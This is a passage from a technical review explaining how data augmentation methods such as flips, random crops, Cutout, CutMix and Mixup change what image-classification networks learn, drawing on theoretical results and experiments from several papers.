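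They then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images with no renditions. On test sets cleaned of natural images, its average accuracy on renditions was 17.8%, compared with 39.6% for a model trained on a random web sample of the same size. On natural photographs, including the difficult ones in ImageNet-A, the model trained without renditions was as robust as the other.

Earlier exposure to drawings explains only part of the difference between teachers and students. Averaged over the four ResNets, the students trailed by about 16 points on ImageNet-R, which consists of renditions, and 13 on sketches. But they also trailed by about 14 points on ImageNet-A and 7 on ObjectNet, which both consist of natural photographs.

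A more general explanation is that the training images do not determine how the student should treat other images. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) argue that infinitely many rules can fit the same limited range of data almost equally well and still disagree outside it. In a controlled study, they also found that having the correct features was necessary but not sufficient for success outside that range. A student that sees its teacher's outputs only on ImageNet photographs could therefore match them closely and still differ from the teacher on a sketch.

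Feature contamination is compatible with this, since it describes which of the many possible rules gradient descent selects. In the simulations, the comparison with linear networks shows that contamination causes the failure. The distillation experiment has no such comparison, so contamination is one of several plausible causes there. How the student copies the teacher also makes some difference. *CLIP-RD* (2026) gained 1.1 to 2.0 points on ImageNet variants by having the student also match relationships between the teacher's representations.

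### Evidence from deep networks

In the most direct test on real images, Zhang and colleagues added a brick-red border to CIFAR-10 training images, regardless of class, and visualised what the later filters of a ResNet-32 trained on them responded to. These filters responded to clearly different colours from those of a network trained on the original images, so the network had learned something about the border. This does not show how much accuracy it would lose if the border changed.

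They also found that neurons in trained networks responded strongly to a few classes and weakly to most others, as the mechanism requires. But some of this asymmetry was present before training in the later blocks of ResNet-50 and in every block of a vision transformer, so the asymmetry alone is weak evidence of contamination.

CLIP is robust even though networks seem to learn background features readily. To explain this, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a network trained on sufficiently varied data still learns these features but represents them along separate directions, where a linear classifier can ignore them. In one test, they trained linear classifiers to tell whether an image was a photograph, painting, cartoon or sketch. The error was 0.19% using representations from a CLIP ResNet-50 and 1.02% using those from a ResNet-50 trained only on the object classes. CLIP therefore kept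 at least as much information about style, yet it recognised objects in unfamiliar sketches more accurately (85.7% compared with 76.5%). Both style errors are small, so this supports the conjecture only weakly.

Later theory suggests why varied training might separate features. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, consider a learner that always picks the simplest solution. For a single task, a direct solution is never more complex than one that first recovers the variables underlying the data. With enough suitable tasks, recovering those variables once and reusing them becomes simpler overall. The theory assumes this preference for simplicity instead of deriving it from gradient descent, so it does not show that training would undo contamination.

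Mixing features in one neuron may also have advantages. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) analysed ReLU networks that performed related tasks in different contexts. The networks favoured structured but mixed representations over strictly separate ones because reusing neurons let them learn faster.

*Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proves that convolutional networks can learn the low number of dimensions underlying clean images even when the backgrounds contain a lot of noise. This result does not rule out contamination, which requires a background feature that recurs with a consistent sign, like daylight in the example. A network can ignore random background noise and still learn such a feature.

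## What happens when augmentation moves, balances or weakens a feature?

Shen and colleagues prove that, with suitable augmentation, the network in the patch data model learns every view, including the rare ones whose examples it would otherwise memorise.

### Balancing the views

They model augmentation as K − 1 transformations that permute the K true features. The first turns v₁ into v₂, v₂ into v₃ and so on, with v_K becoming v₁. The second shifts every feature by two places, and the rest continue the pattern. The augmented training set has nK examples, made up of the n originals and all their transformed copies. Each feature appears in n of them, so its frequency is 1/K however rare it was before augmentation.

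Theorem 4 covers training on this set, under the same conditions as their theorem on standard training. With probability close to 1, the network classifies every augmented example with a solid margin after about

K/(ησ₀^(q−2))

steps. At that point its error rate on new examples is at most nK divided by a power of d, which is close to zero in high dimensions. In the setting where one common view covers half the examples, standard training left an error of at least about 25%. A network that has learned every view also stays accurate if the mix of views changes, for instance on a farm where most cows face left.

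This follows from the cutoff for memorisation, under which the network learns a view only if the number of training examples that show it is well above σ^q. With augmentation, n examples show each view, so the network learns every view if n is well above σ^q.

In the worked example, with 950 right-facing cows, 50 left-facing ones and σ = 4, adding a flipped copy of every photograph gives 2,000 photographs, half facing each way. Each view now takes 1/0.5 = 2 units of time to learn, and the noise in any one photograph takes 2,000/4³, or about 31. The network therefore fits all the photographs at time 2, long before it could memorise their noise. Flipping makes the common view take about twice as long to learn as before and cuts the time for the rare view to a tenth.

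Flipping balances the views and also changes the noise, and the model lets us separate the two effects:

| Training set | Right-facing view | Left-facing view | Noise of one photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs | 1 | 20 | 16 |
| Add flipped copies with new noise | 2 | 2 | 31 |
| Add flipped copies with the same noise | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Add unflipped copies with new noise | 1 | 20 | 31 |

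Either effect alone is enough here, although new noise without flipping leaves a much smaller gap. With many views, the new noise matters more. If the 1,000 photographs show 20 equally common views, each view takes 20 units to learn, so the network memorises the noise first, at time 16. Turning every photograph into all 20 views doesn't change how common each view is, so each still takes 20 units to learn. But if every copy has new noise, memorising one copy takes about 310 units, so the network learns the views first.

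### What the theorem assumes about the transformation

The result depends on a transformation that turns common views into rare ones and makes the noise in each copy nearly independent of the noise in the original. A flip turns a right-facing cow into a left-facing one, but no simple transformation turns a side view of a cow into a front view, so flipping would not help a network that had memorised the few front views.

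In the proof, the transformations rearrange the coordinates of each patch so that no coordinate stays in place. In high dimensions, a noise vector rearranged this way is almost at right angles to the original. Flips and shifts also rearrange pixels, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a copy shifted by one pixel keeps most of what was peculiar to the original. In the example with 20 views, if the noise in any two copies of a photograph overlapped by half, memorising that noise would take roughly 30 units of time instead of 310, not much longer than the 20 needed to learn the views.

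Theorem 4, like Theorem 3, covers training only until the network first fits its training set. Augmentation does not always make the network reach that point sooner. In Shen and colleagues' example parameter setting, the number of views grows with d, and the augmented network needs about d^0.03 times as many steps as the unaugmented one.

### Weakening one of two features

Many images show several true features, such as the nose and the tail of an aeroplane. Once a network has learned the nose, gradient starvation can keep it from learning the tail, even though neither is rare. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* that randomly weakening features can prevent this.

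The data have k classes with two true features each. Most images show both features at a strength of at least 1, and a small share show only one of them clearly. With a fixed probability, the augmentation weakens one randomly chosen feature of an image to a strength that can be below 0.4. Without augmentation, the network learns one feature of each class, and its total response to the other stays below 1/polylog(k), which shrinks as the number of classes grows. With augmentation, its response to both grows to at least order log k. Both networks correctly classify new images that show both features, but the one trained without augmentation fails on images that show only the feature it missed.

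Suppose a network trained with the logistic loss recognises aeroplanes by the nose with a margin of 5. The slope of the loss is then about 0.007. If augmentation hides most of the nose and the margin falls to 1, the slope rises to 0.27. Doing this to a quarter of the images makes the average gradient for learning the tail about eleven times larger.

Random crops and colour changes can have this effect, but only if they sometimes leave intact the feature the network has not yet learned. The theorem assumes that the augmentation is equally likely to weaken either feature, and that it leaves the other intact. Crops that nearly always kept the nose and cut off the tail would make the imbalance worse.

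### Moving a shortcut without touching the animal

Shen and colleagues tested the idea on a spurious feature, using the 32 × 32 pixel colour images of cats and dogs in CIFAR-10. They drew one row of 32 random values with a standard deviation of 25 and added it to the first colour channel in a fraction p of the training images. They put the same row in the upper half of cat images and the lower half of dog images, so only its position indicated the label.

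They trained a ResNet20, a small convolutional network, for 120 passes in three ways:

- Without augmentation, they cut the central 28 × 28 pixels from every image.
- With random crops, they cut out a different 28 × 28 square on each pass, which moved both the animal and the row.
- In the third version, they moved only the row, by up to two pixels up or down on each pass, and then used the central crop.

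The test images were central crops without the row. Shen and colleagues tested several values of p and three pairs of row positions, and averaged the results over five runs. With rows numbered from 0 at the top, the pairs (cat row first, then dog row) were 9 and 22, 12 and 19, and 15 and 16.

When the cat row starts at position 15 and the dog row at 16, moving them can put the cat row anywhere from 13 to 17 and the dog row anywhere from 14 to 18, so most positions reveal little about the label. With either augmentation, test accuracy stayed about the same for almost all values of p, as expected if augmentation destroys the shortcut.

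Moving the row improved test accuracy for the other two pairs of starting positions (9 and 22, and 12 and 19). With 9 and 22, accuracy improved even though the row stays between 7 and 11 for cats and between 20 and 24 for dogs, so its position still identifies the class of every image that contains it. Random crops sometimes raised accuracy further.

Random crops alone could not have shown why accuracy improved, because they also move the animal. This may teach the network to recognise cats in different positions, which would help regardless of the row. When only the row moves, the cats and dogs stay in the same places on every pass, so the improvement must come from a change in how the network uses the row. The test images contain no row, so the higher accuracy also means that the network learned more about the animals.

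The speed formula for shortcuts suggests how this could happen. In the grass example, a shortcut whose frequency differed by 0.8 between the classes took 2.5 units to learn, while the cow views took 10 units each. If augmentation spreads the shortcut evenly over five positions and the network has to learn each position as a separate feature, each has a frequency gap of only 0.16 and takes 12.5 units, so the network learns the cow views first. A convolutional network applies the same filters in every row, so the real slowdown is probably less than fivefold. The experiment by Shen and colleagues supports this explanation, but they measured accuracy at the end of training rather than learning speeds.

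A spurious feature is especially harmful when every training image contains it. *Understanding neural network training from the perspective of feature learning*, a set of lecture slides by Shen, Bubeck and colleagues, describes a network trained on such images without pretraining, in a similar cat-and-dog task. Its accuracy on images without the feature approached 50%, no better than guessing.

### Noise on the easiest feature

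Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. The network receives two differently altered copies of each image and learns to give similar representations to copies of the same image and different representations to copies of different images. Any feature that remains in both copies can help the network match them. For example, two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so the network can match them by colour alone unless the augmentation also changes the colours.

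In *Feature Dropout* (2023), Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues argued that an augmentation can help by destroying information a later task needs, provided it does so only some of the time. Researchers had commonly held that good augmentations should preserve that information. The team made three datasets by overlaying CIFAR-10 photographs with a coloured shape, four copies of a handwritten digit or four copies of a letter. A fourth dataset combined spoken digits with background sounds. They trained a ResNet-18 contrastively for 200 passes through the data, froze it, and fitted one linear classifier to recognise the photographed object and another to recognise the overlay.

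The network learned the overlays well, but this made it learn less about the photographs. When Tamkin and colleagues removed the overlay from a random share of the training inputs, the network learned more about the photographs and, over a range of removal rates, still learned the overlays well.

Tamkin and colleagues also tested viewmaker networks, which learn to make the small alterations that most disrupt the matching task. These networks often damaged the overlay without being instructed to, for instance by drawing extra strokes on the digits. In a further test, the researchers prevented the viewmaker from altering the overlay. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first for the photograph and then for the overlay.

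| Overlay | Standard augmentations | Viewmaker | Viewmaker kept off the overlay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.2 | 84.5 | – |
| Shape | 76.0 / 100.0 | 79.8 / 100.0 | 26.0 / 95.8 |
| Digit | 58.8 / 86.7 | 69.3 / 94.3 | 50.7 / 95.0 |
| Letter | 74.8 / 94.1 | 71.9 / 96.9 | 23.2 / 71.8 |

The viewmaker did better than standard augmentations on both tasks with digits, but slightly worse on photographs with letters. The last column exaggerates the benefit of damaging the overlay, because the restricted viewmaker could still disrupt the photograph. This made the overlay the most reliable way to match the copies, and the network learned little else. On photographs of faces with no artificial feature added, the viewmaker's average F1 score over 40 attributes was 0.509, compared with 0.334 for standard augmentations.

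Tamkin and colleagues prove an accompanying theorem for a linear model with K features. Feature k has a correlation αₖ between the two copies, and adding noise to the feature in one copy lowers αₖ. If the network has partly learned one feature, adding noise to that feature makes the next step of gradient descent improve the others more, on average. The result applies to features that the network has not yet learned well, and it requires small weights.

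The reason is similar to gradient starvation. If pᵢᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct match for example i, the gradient for learning a weak feature grows roughly with the sum of 1 − pᵢᵢ. Noise in the strong feature causes matching errors, which restore this gradient.

Because the theorem covers only one training step, Tamkin and colleagues also simulated longer training with one weak feature and 50 strong ones. They trained the model for 50 steps without noise, then for 100 more with noise added to all the strong features. The model learned the weak feature faster than it did without noise, with little harm to its learning of the strong ones. The benefit was smaller with fewer strong features or with noise on fewer of them.

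### Does this still matter at scale?

Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, studied DINOv2, a method that trains a network without labels to give matching outputs for different crops of an image. DINOv2 normally applies random changes, such as colour shifts and blur, to each crop separately. They also tested a version that applied the same changes to all crops of an image. This still enlarged the dataset but no longer trained the network to ignore the changes. The network became slightly less invariant to them: the average similarity between its representations of altered copies was 0.64, compared with 0.69 for the standard version.

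Both versions exceeded 80% accuracy on ImageNet with each of three training sets, the largest with about 140 million images. The normal version was still more accurate, but Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that enlarging the data matters more than enforcing invariance. The version with shared changes did better on five of six tests with satellite and medical images.

These results also limit how much feature dropout can explain. When all crops of an image received the same colour changes, colour remained an easy way to match them, yet the network still learned to recognise objects well. Moutakanni and colleagues even reached 84.0% with no colour changes, using only crops of a fixed scale and masks that hid parts of the image. It seems that augmentation need not disrupt the colour shortcut if there is enough varied data and training. However, cropping and masking still hide some features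 some of the time, so the experiment did not remove feature dropout entirely.

### Are augmented networks invariant?

Shen and colleagues prefer their account to the invariance account partly because augmented networks often respond differently to an image and a slightly shifted copy. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) measured this in networks trained with random crops and rescaling. When photographs were shrunk, placed on a black background and shifted by one pixel, the predictions of two versions of ResNet-50 changed for 20% and 29% of the images. When ordinary crops were shifted by one pixel, the predictions changed for 6% and 14%.

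The sensitivity was near zero for photographs most typical of the training set and approached 30% for the least typical, even with ordinary crops. Azulay and Weiss conclude that augmentation teaches invariance only for images similar to those in training. Some of the sensitivity comes from the architecture. Convolutional networks often skip positions between layers, and a one-pixel shift changes which positions they keep.

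This result rules out the idea that augmentation teaches a general rule about shifts, but it does not show that augmentation works by changing learning speeds. Azulay and Weiss point out that a support vector machine trained on shifted copies would also be invariant only to shifts of familiar patterns. Such a model uses a fixed measure of similarity, so it does not learn some features before others. The result also does not contradict the theorems in favour of invariance, since they concern accuracy on the data distribution and not on unusual images.

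Other evidence favours the invariance account. *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kauderer-Abrams, 2018) found that augmentation did more than architectural choices, such as the number of pooling layers, to make representations invariant to shifts. *Generalization to translation shifts* (Gunasekar, 2022) placed CIFAR-10 images in a larger frame and trained networks with flips and random shifts of up to four pixels. A ResNet-18 trained this way scored between 95.6% and 96.0% wherever the test image was in the frame, including at shifts of eight pixels in each direction. Without augmentation, the same network scored between 88.0% and 91.5%.

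Gunasekar also co-wrote *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, and the two results are compatible. The shift experiment used images of the same kind as the training images, and Azulay and Weiss also found little sensitivity on such images. Still, the network stayed accurate when images were shifted twice as far as in training. If augmentation only made particular shifted views more common, it should not have helped with positions that never appeared in training. The network must have learned something that carries over between positions, and its convolutional filters probably made this easier.

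Training on much larger datasets has made predictions less sensitive to small shifts, but representations have improved less. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that a random one-pixel shift changed the predicted class for 2.4% of images with DINOv2 and 5.6% with OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP. For about 40% of images, at least one such shift changed which other picture of the same class had the most similar representation. This test is strict because 1,300 pictures of one class can include several almost equally good matches.

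The result from moving the row is better evidence for the learning-speed account than any of these measurements. Moving the row helped, even though invariance to small shifts would have left the shortcut fully usable. A network that ignored shifts of two pixels could still tell the upper half of an image from the lower half.

Another possible explanation is that moving the row helps because it adds randomness to training. *How Much Data Is Augmentation Worth?* (Geiping et al., 2022) attributes much of the benefit of augmentation to added randomness, which leads to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. One could separate the explanations by keeping the cat and dog rows fixed and moving a second row that has no link to the label. If randomness were responsible, this should help about as much as moving the cat and dog rows.

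## What do cutting out and mixing parts of images change?

Flipping helps with a rare view only if that view is the mirror image of a common one, so it would not help with black cows in a training set of mostly brown ones. Cutout, CutMix and Mixup do not require this. Cutout deletes part of an image, while CutMix and Mixup combine the image with another. In theory, all three can make a network learn features it would otherwise miss, though in different ways.

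### A patch model with strong and weak noise

Oh and Yun compare standard training, Cutout and CutMix on a version of the patch data model. Each class has its own features, some common, some rare and some very rare. As before, one of an image's P patches holds a feature and another holds strong Gaussian noise. Here the patch with strong noise also holds a faint trace of a common feature, which is equally likely to come from either class, and the remaining patches hold weaker noise.

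The network has one filter for each of the two classes and sums the difference between their responses over all patches. Its activation is a smoothed leaky ReLU, with a slope of 1 for strong positive responses and a small positive slope for negative ones.

Early in training, the network's response to a feature grows at a speed proportional to the number of examples that show the feature. Its response to the noise in one patch grows at a speed proportional to the noise's squared length. (With the cubic activation described earlier, the cube of the length mattered, because stronger responses grew faster.) Oh and Yun assume that the speeds fall in this order, with wide gaps between them:

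common features > strong noise > rare features > weak noise > very rare features.

Standard training goes through the same three phases as in the earlier example of left-facing cows. The network first learns the common features, then fits the remaining images by memorising their strong noise. After that, the gradient is too small for it to learn the rare and very rare features properly.

By the end of training, the network responds slightly to rare features, but more to the faint trace of a common feature. In a new image with a rare feature, this trace determines the network's prediction, which is right only half the time. The table gives the test accuracy that Oh and Yun prove for each method, up to a vanishing error, and the values for an example in which 80% of images show common features, 15% rare ones and 5% very rare ones.

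| Training method | Test accuracy | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 1 − ½ × (share of rare and very rare) | 90% |
| Cutout | 1 − ½ × (share of very rare) | 97.5% |
| CutMix | almost 1 | almost 100% |

### Why deleting patches helps with rare features

In the model, Cutout deletes a fixed number of randomly chosen patches, fewer than half, and keeps the label. Some of the resulting copies lose the strong noise but keep the feature. The network cannot classify these copies by the noise it memorised, so they produce a large gradient again. They contain only the feature and weak noise, and the network learns a rare feature faster than weak noise. If Cutout deletes two of eight patches, about 21% of the copies lose the strong noise but keep the feature, and about 4% lose both.

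Cutout does not help the network learn very rare features, because the network memorises even weak noise faster than it learns them. An image with eight patches has six with weak noise, and Cutout deletes at most three patches, so every copy still contains some weak noise.

Cutout also makes the network memorise more. Oh and Yun prove that the network eventually classifies every copy correctly, including those without a feature patch. The network can classify those copies only by their noise, so it must memorise noise even in images whose feature it has learned. In the model, this hardly affects accuracy on new images, because their noise is different. A larger cut removes both the strong noise and the feature more often, so the best size balances these two effects.

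### Why CutMix gives every patch equal weight

CutMix replaces some patches of one image with the patches from the same positions in another. Oh and Yun choose the number of replaced patches at random, anywhere from none to all. CutMix mixes the labels in the same proportion. If six of eight patches come from a photograph of a cow and two from a photograph of a horse, the label is 75% cow and 25% horse, regardless of which six patches come from the cow photograph.

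Suppose that the network recognises the cow from a single patch. Its output then depends on whether that patch is among the six, although the label is the same either way. The logistic loss is convex, so varying outputs for the same label give a higher average loss than a constant output at their mean. The loss is therefore lowest when the output does not depend on which six patches remain, which means that each patch of the cow photograph has to contribute equally. (A full proof must also rule out contributions that depend on a patch's position.)

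Oh and Yun prove that at the global minimum of the CutMix loss, every patch in the training images of one class contributes the same amount to the output, whether it holds a common feature, a very rare one or noise. This is possible because the dimension d is larger than the total number of training patches, so the network can adjust its response to each one. Gradient descent gets close to this minimum in a polynomial number of steps.

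With eight patches and two classes of equal size, the loss is lowest when each patch adds about 0.46 to the margin, for a total of about 3.7 per training image. The margin stops growing because an overconfident network does badly on mixed images. A very rare feature that contributes less than its share therefore continues to produce a gradient, whereas in standard training that gradient fades once the network has memorised the noise. In a new image, the feature patch is the only one the network has learned, so the margin is about 0.46, still much more than the faint trace contributes.

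Equal weight also means the network memorises the noise in every patch, which Oh and Yun warn could reduce accuracy on real images. Their earlier paper on linear classifiers, *Provable Benefit of Mixup for Finding Optimal Decision Boundaries* (2023), showed that Mixup-style methods that combine images by masking, as CutMix does, can distort the loss so that its minimum is not the most accurate classifier.

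### Simulation and photographs

Oh and Yun also simulated the three methods with 300 examples of three patches each and 2,000 dimensions per patch. The feature frequencies were 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 (strong) or 0.15 (weak) in each coordinate. Cutout deleted one patch. As the theory predicted, standard training learned only the common features, Cutout also learned the rare ones, and CutMix learned all three kinds almost equally well.

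Oh and Yun acknowledge that the settings do not match the theorems' assumptions exactly. The theorems require at least eight patches, and the learning speeds are not in the assumed order. The table compares the number of examples that show each feature with the squared length of the noise. The last column counts only the examples from one class, because each class has its own features.

| What the network can learn | Speed, counting both classes | Speed, counting one class |
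| --- | --- | --- |
| Common feature | 240 | 120 |
| Strong noise | 125 | 125 |
| Rare feature | 45 | 22.5 |
| Weak noise | 45 | 45 |
| Very rare feature | 15 | 7.5 |

The factor of two between the columns does not affect the theorems, which assume that the gaps grow without limit, but it matters in the simulation. When we count only one class, as the update equation does, the strong noise is slightly faster than the common feature, and the weak noise is twice as fast as the rare feature. Oh and Yun take the agreement between simulation and theory as a sign that their analysis holds beyond its assumptions. They found the same pattern with ten neurons per class and an ordinary smoothed ReLU, where the rare feature and the weak noise had almost equal speeds (30 and 29).

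On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with crops and flips reached 95.16% accuracy. Adding Cutout raised this to 96.05%, and adding CutMix instead raised it to 96.29%. To find out whether the gains came from unusual images, Oh and Yun trained on a tenth of the data and examined the misclassified images in the rest, using a published score for how easy each image is to classify. The average score was 0.687 with standard training, 0.679 with Cutout and 0.670 with CutMix, so the errors shifted slightly towards harder images, as the theory predicts. But any method that improves accuracy by fixing the easier mistakes would have the same effect, so this is weak evidence that the networks learned rarer features.

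### How Mixup links a rare feature to a common one

Mixup blends two whole images x₁ and x₂ into λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and blends their labels with the same weights. In *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023) analyse it in a patch model where each class has a common feature v and a rare feature v′, which appears in a fraction ρ of the images. Their network squares its filters' responses, and they fix λ at a value between ½ and 1.

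Let a be a filter's response to the common feature v, and b its response to the rare feature v′, which appears in a fraction ρ of the images. In standard training, ignoring constants, b grows at the rate ρb, which is slow because both ρ and b are small. Zou and colleagues set ρ to about n^(−3/4), where n is the number of images, and the squared length of the noise to about √n. With 10,000 images, only about ten show the rare feature, and the squared length is about 100. The network's response to the noise therefore grows roughly ten times as fast as its response to the rare feature, so the network memorises those ten images.

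Zou and colleagues prove that standard training has a test error of at least ρ/2.01. In this example, that bound is only about 0.05%, so the theorem shows that the network misses the rare feature, but it doesn't show that the network loses much accuracy.

When Mixup blends two images of the same class, the common feature of one can land on the rare feature of the other. The patch then contains λv + (1 − λ)v′. A filter that already responds to v responds to this patch, and training pushes the filter towards everything in it, including v′. The response to the rare feature now grows at a rate of about

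db/dt ≈ (ρ/P) a,

where 1/P is the chance that the two features are in the same position. The response a grows quickly and pulls b up with it, instead of leaving b to grow from its tiny starting value. In feature contamination, a neuron that responds to the true feature picks up the background in a similar way, but here it picks up something useful.

Blends of different classes do not cancel this effect. Suppose λ is 0.7 and the untrained network gives both classes a probability of 0.5. A blend labeled 70% cow pushes the cow output up with a strength of 0.2, and the reverse blend, labeled 30% cow, pushes it down equally strongly. In both blends, the product of the two images' features is scaled by 0.7 × 0.3, so their effects on linking one image's feature to the other's cancel. Blends of two cow photographs push the cow output up with the full strength of 0.5. The common cow feature therefore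 strengthens the response to the rare cow feature but not to the other class's rare feature.

Zou and colleagues prove that the test error is close to zero at some point in training with Mixup. At that point, the network's response to the rare feature is still only about ρ times as strong as its response to the common one. This is enough because the misleading traces of common features in their data are even weaker, at about 1/n.

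### Images and labels mixed in different proportions

The original explanation for Mixup's success was that it encourages the network to behave linearly between training images. If so, the images and labels should need the same proportions. Zou and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and VGG16, using no crops, flips or weight decay. They compared standard training and ordinary Mixup, with λ drawn evenly between 0.5 and 1, to three mismatched versions:

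- The label weight was 1.5 − λ, so an image that was 90% cow had a label of only 60% cow.
- The label weight was a separate random number between 0.5 and 1.
- The image weight was always 0.7 and the label weight always 0.8.

Mismatched mixing still improved substantially on standard training, and some versions matched or exceeded ordinary Mixup, so linear behaviour cannot be the whole explanation. Zou and colleagues point out that the feature-learning account is compatible with this result. For blends of different classes, the upward and downward pushes still cancel when the label weight differs from λ, while blends of two images from the same class keep their original label.

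### When does the benefit arise?

In Zou and colleagues' analysis, Mixup helps early in training, while the network's outputs are still small. Switching to standard training afterwards cannot weaken the network's response to the rare feature, because every later update strengthens that response or leaves it unchanged. They confirmed this on 300 artificial examples, 10% of which had rare features. When they switched Mixup off halfway through 20,000 steps, the response to the rare feature did not fall and the response to the common one rose.

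In experiments on CIFAR-10, Mixup was switched off after 50, 125 or 150 of 200 rounds of training. In a ResNet-18 trained without other augmentation, switching it off after 125 rounds gave substantially higher test accuracy than using it throughout. When training also included crops, flips and weight decay, switching Mixup off after 150 rounds was better than using it throughout for all four networks tested, most clearly for the two simpler ones, LeNet and VGG16.

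These results show that Mixup is unnecessary late in training, but not that it helps in the way the theory describes. The theory's early phase ends before the network has fitted anything, whereas a network has learned most of what it will by round 125. Turning Mixup off late in training could also help simply because the network finishes on unblended images like those in the test set.

CutMix does not blend features within a patch, so a common feature cannot help the network learn a rare one as it can in Mixup. CutMix's advantage comes from the minimum of its loss, which the network approaches late in training. In Oh and Yun's simulation, the CutMix network's output for the common feature did not rise steadily, and it ended at nearly the same level as the outputs for the rarer features. They take this as a sign that Mixup and CutMix work by different mechanisms. But the analyses of the two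 methods also use different activation functions and noise levels, which may explain some of the contrast.

### Midpoint Mixup

Mixup can also help late in training. *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where λ is always ½, so each training image is an equal blend of two images. The data have many classes, each with two features. Every image shows both features of its class, and when one is stronger, the other is weaker.

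In the simplest version, a linear model's score for an image's class is β times the model's response to one feature plus (1 − β) times its response to the other, where β varies between 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose the responses are 10 and 0 for every class. A cow photograph with β = 0.9 then scores 9, and a horse photograph with β = 0.2 scores 2. An equal blend of the two scores 4.5 for cow and 1 for horse, which gives a probability of about 97% for cow, although the label is 50%. If both responses are 5, every photograph scores 5 and every equal blend of two classes gives exactly 50%. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a linear model can reach the lowest possible loss only if it responds equally to both features.

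Under midpoint Mixup, a feature that the network has learned much less than the other still receives a gradient of at least order 1/k², where k is the number of classes. In standard training, its gradient can become much smaller. Linear models nevertheless learn both features on these data with either method. For two-layer convolutional networks, Chidambaram and colleagues prove that standard training learns exactly one feature for almost every class, even over a polynomially long time, while midpoint Mixup learns both. Both networks correctly classify new images from the same distribution, so the difference matters only when one of the features is missing. The data model contains no Gaussian noise, so this benefit does not come from preventing memorisation.

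They tested this on real images with a planted shortcut. They attached an image from another class to each training image as extra colour channels, always pairing a given label with the same second class. They multiplied the true image by a random number γ between 0 and 1 and the attached one by 1 − γ. They left the extra channels blank in the test images. The table shows the test error of ResNet-18 in per cent, averaged over five runs.

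| Dataset | Standard training | Midpoint Mixup | Ordinary Mixup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16.55 | 14.84 | 9.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.77 | 22.29 | 18.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.28 | 53.61 | 53.42 |

Both forms of Mixup helped the network learn the true image alongside the shortcut. The setup made this easier, because the attached image is faint when γ is close to 1, which weakens the shortcut even without Mixup. Ordinary Mixup did better than the midpoint version, although the equal-response result is exact only for the midpoint. Chidambaram and colleagues expect other reasonable proportions to give nearly equal responses.

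### Separating removal from mixing

CutMix removes parts of an image and adds parts of another. Li and colleagues analyse these two effects separately. They find that removal makes the network learn both of two features by weakening one of them at random, a result that also covers Cutout, crops and colour changes. With mixing, they find that the network responds more strongly to the features it uses but still learns only one of the two for each class.

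In their data, features of the correct class have a strength of at least 1, and features of other classes have a strength of at most 0.4, a gap of 0.6. Mixing weakens the correct features by C₂ and strengthens the others by C₃, which narrows the gap to 0.6 − C₂ − C₃. To achieve the same margin, the network has to increase its total response to the features of each class by a factor of at least

0.6/(0.6 − C₂ − C₃).

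If C₂ and C₃ are both 0.2, the factor is 3. Li and colleagues prove that this improves accuracy on test images with stronger noise but leaves it unchanged on ordinary ones. Combining removal with mixing gives both benefits.

Li and colleagues' theorem on mixing does not cover midpoint Mixup, so it does not contradict Chidambaram and colleagues' proof that midpoint Mixup learns both features. The theorem assumes that C₂ + C₃ is below 0.6, so that the correct features stay stronger than the others. In an equal blend of two images whose features have a strength of 1, both classes' features have a strength of 0.5. This makes C₂ = 0.5 and C₃ = 0.1, which add up to exactly 0.6.

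The disagreement with Zou and colleagues probably has a different cause. In their model, common features strengthen rare ones through blends of two images from the same class. These make up half of all blends when there are two classes but only about one in k when there are k classes, and Li and colleagues study the case where k is large. Li and colleagues also do not study rare features that compete with memorised noise.

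Li and colleagues trained VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Augmentation | CIFAR-100, VGG | CIFAR-100, DenseNet | Tiny-ImageNet, VGG | Tiny-ImageNet, DenseNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.69 | 73.75 | 50.65 | 62.28 |
| Cutout | 66.86 | 77.60 | 54.56 | 64.63 |
| Random crops | 69.27 | 77.83 | 56.22 | 65.32 |
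| Mixup | 67.41 | 75.55 | 54.93 | 64.93 |
| CutMix | 71.53 | 79.24 | 59.13 | 68.20 |
| Random crops and Mixup | 71.39 | 79.59 | 58.92 | 68.05 |

For DenseNet, the gain from combining crops and Mixup was almost exactly the sum of their separate gains, and for VGG it was somewhat less. This fits the idea that removal and mixing do different things. CutMix did about as well as the combination. The theorem predicts that Mixup alone will not change accuracy on ordinary test images, but it raised accuracy by 1.8 to 4.3 points. Real test images may be noisy enough to benefit from stronger responses, or Mixup may teach networks additional features.

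### What would equal weight do to a recurring spurious patch?

Oh and Yun's data contain no spurious patch that recurs with the label, so the following example is an inference from their result. Suppose every cow photograph in the training set has the same watermark in one patch, and all the horse photographs share a different one. A network trained the standard way could fit all the photographs by their watermarks and ignore the animals. At the minimum of the CutMix loss, the watermark and the animal would contribute equally. The network would then recognise a cow without a watermark but be undecided about a cow with the horse watermark.

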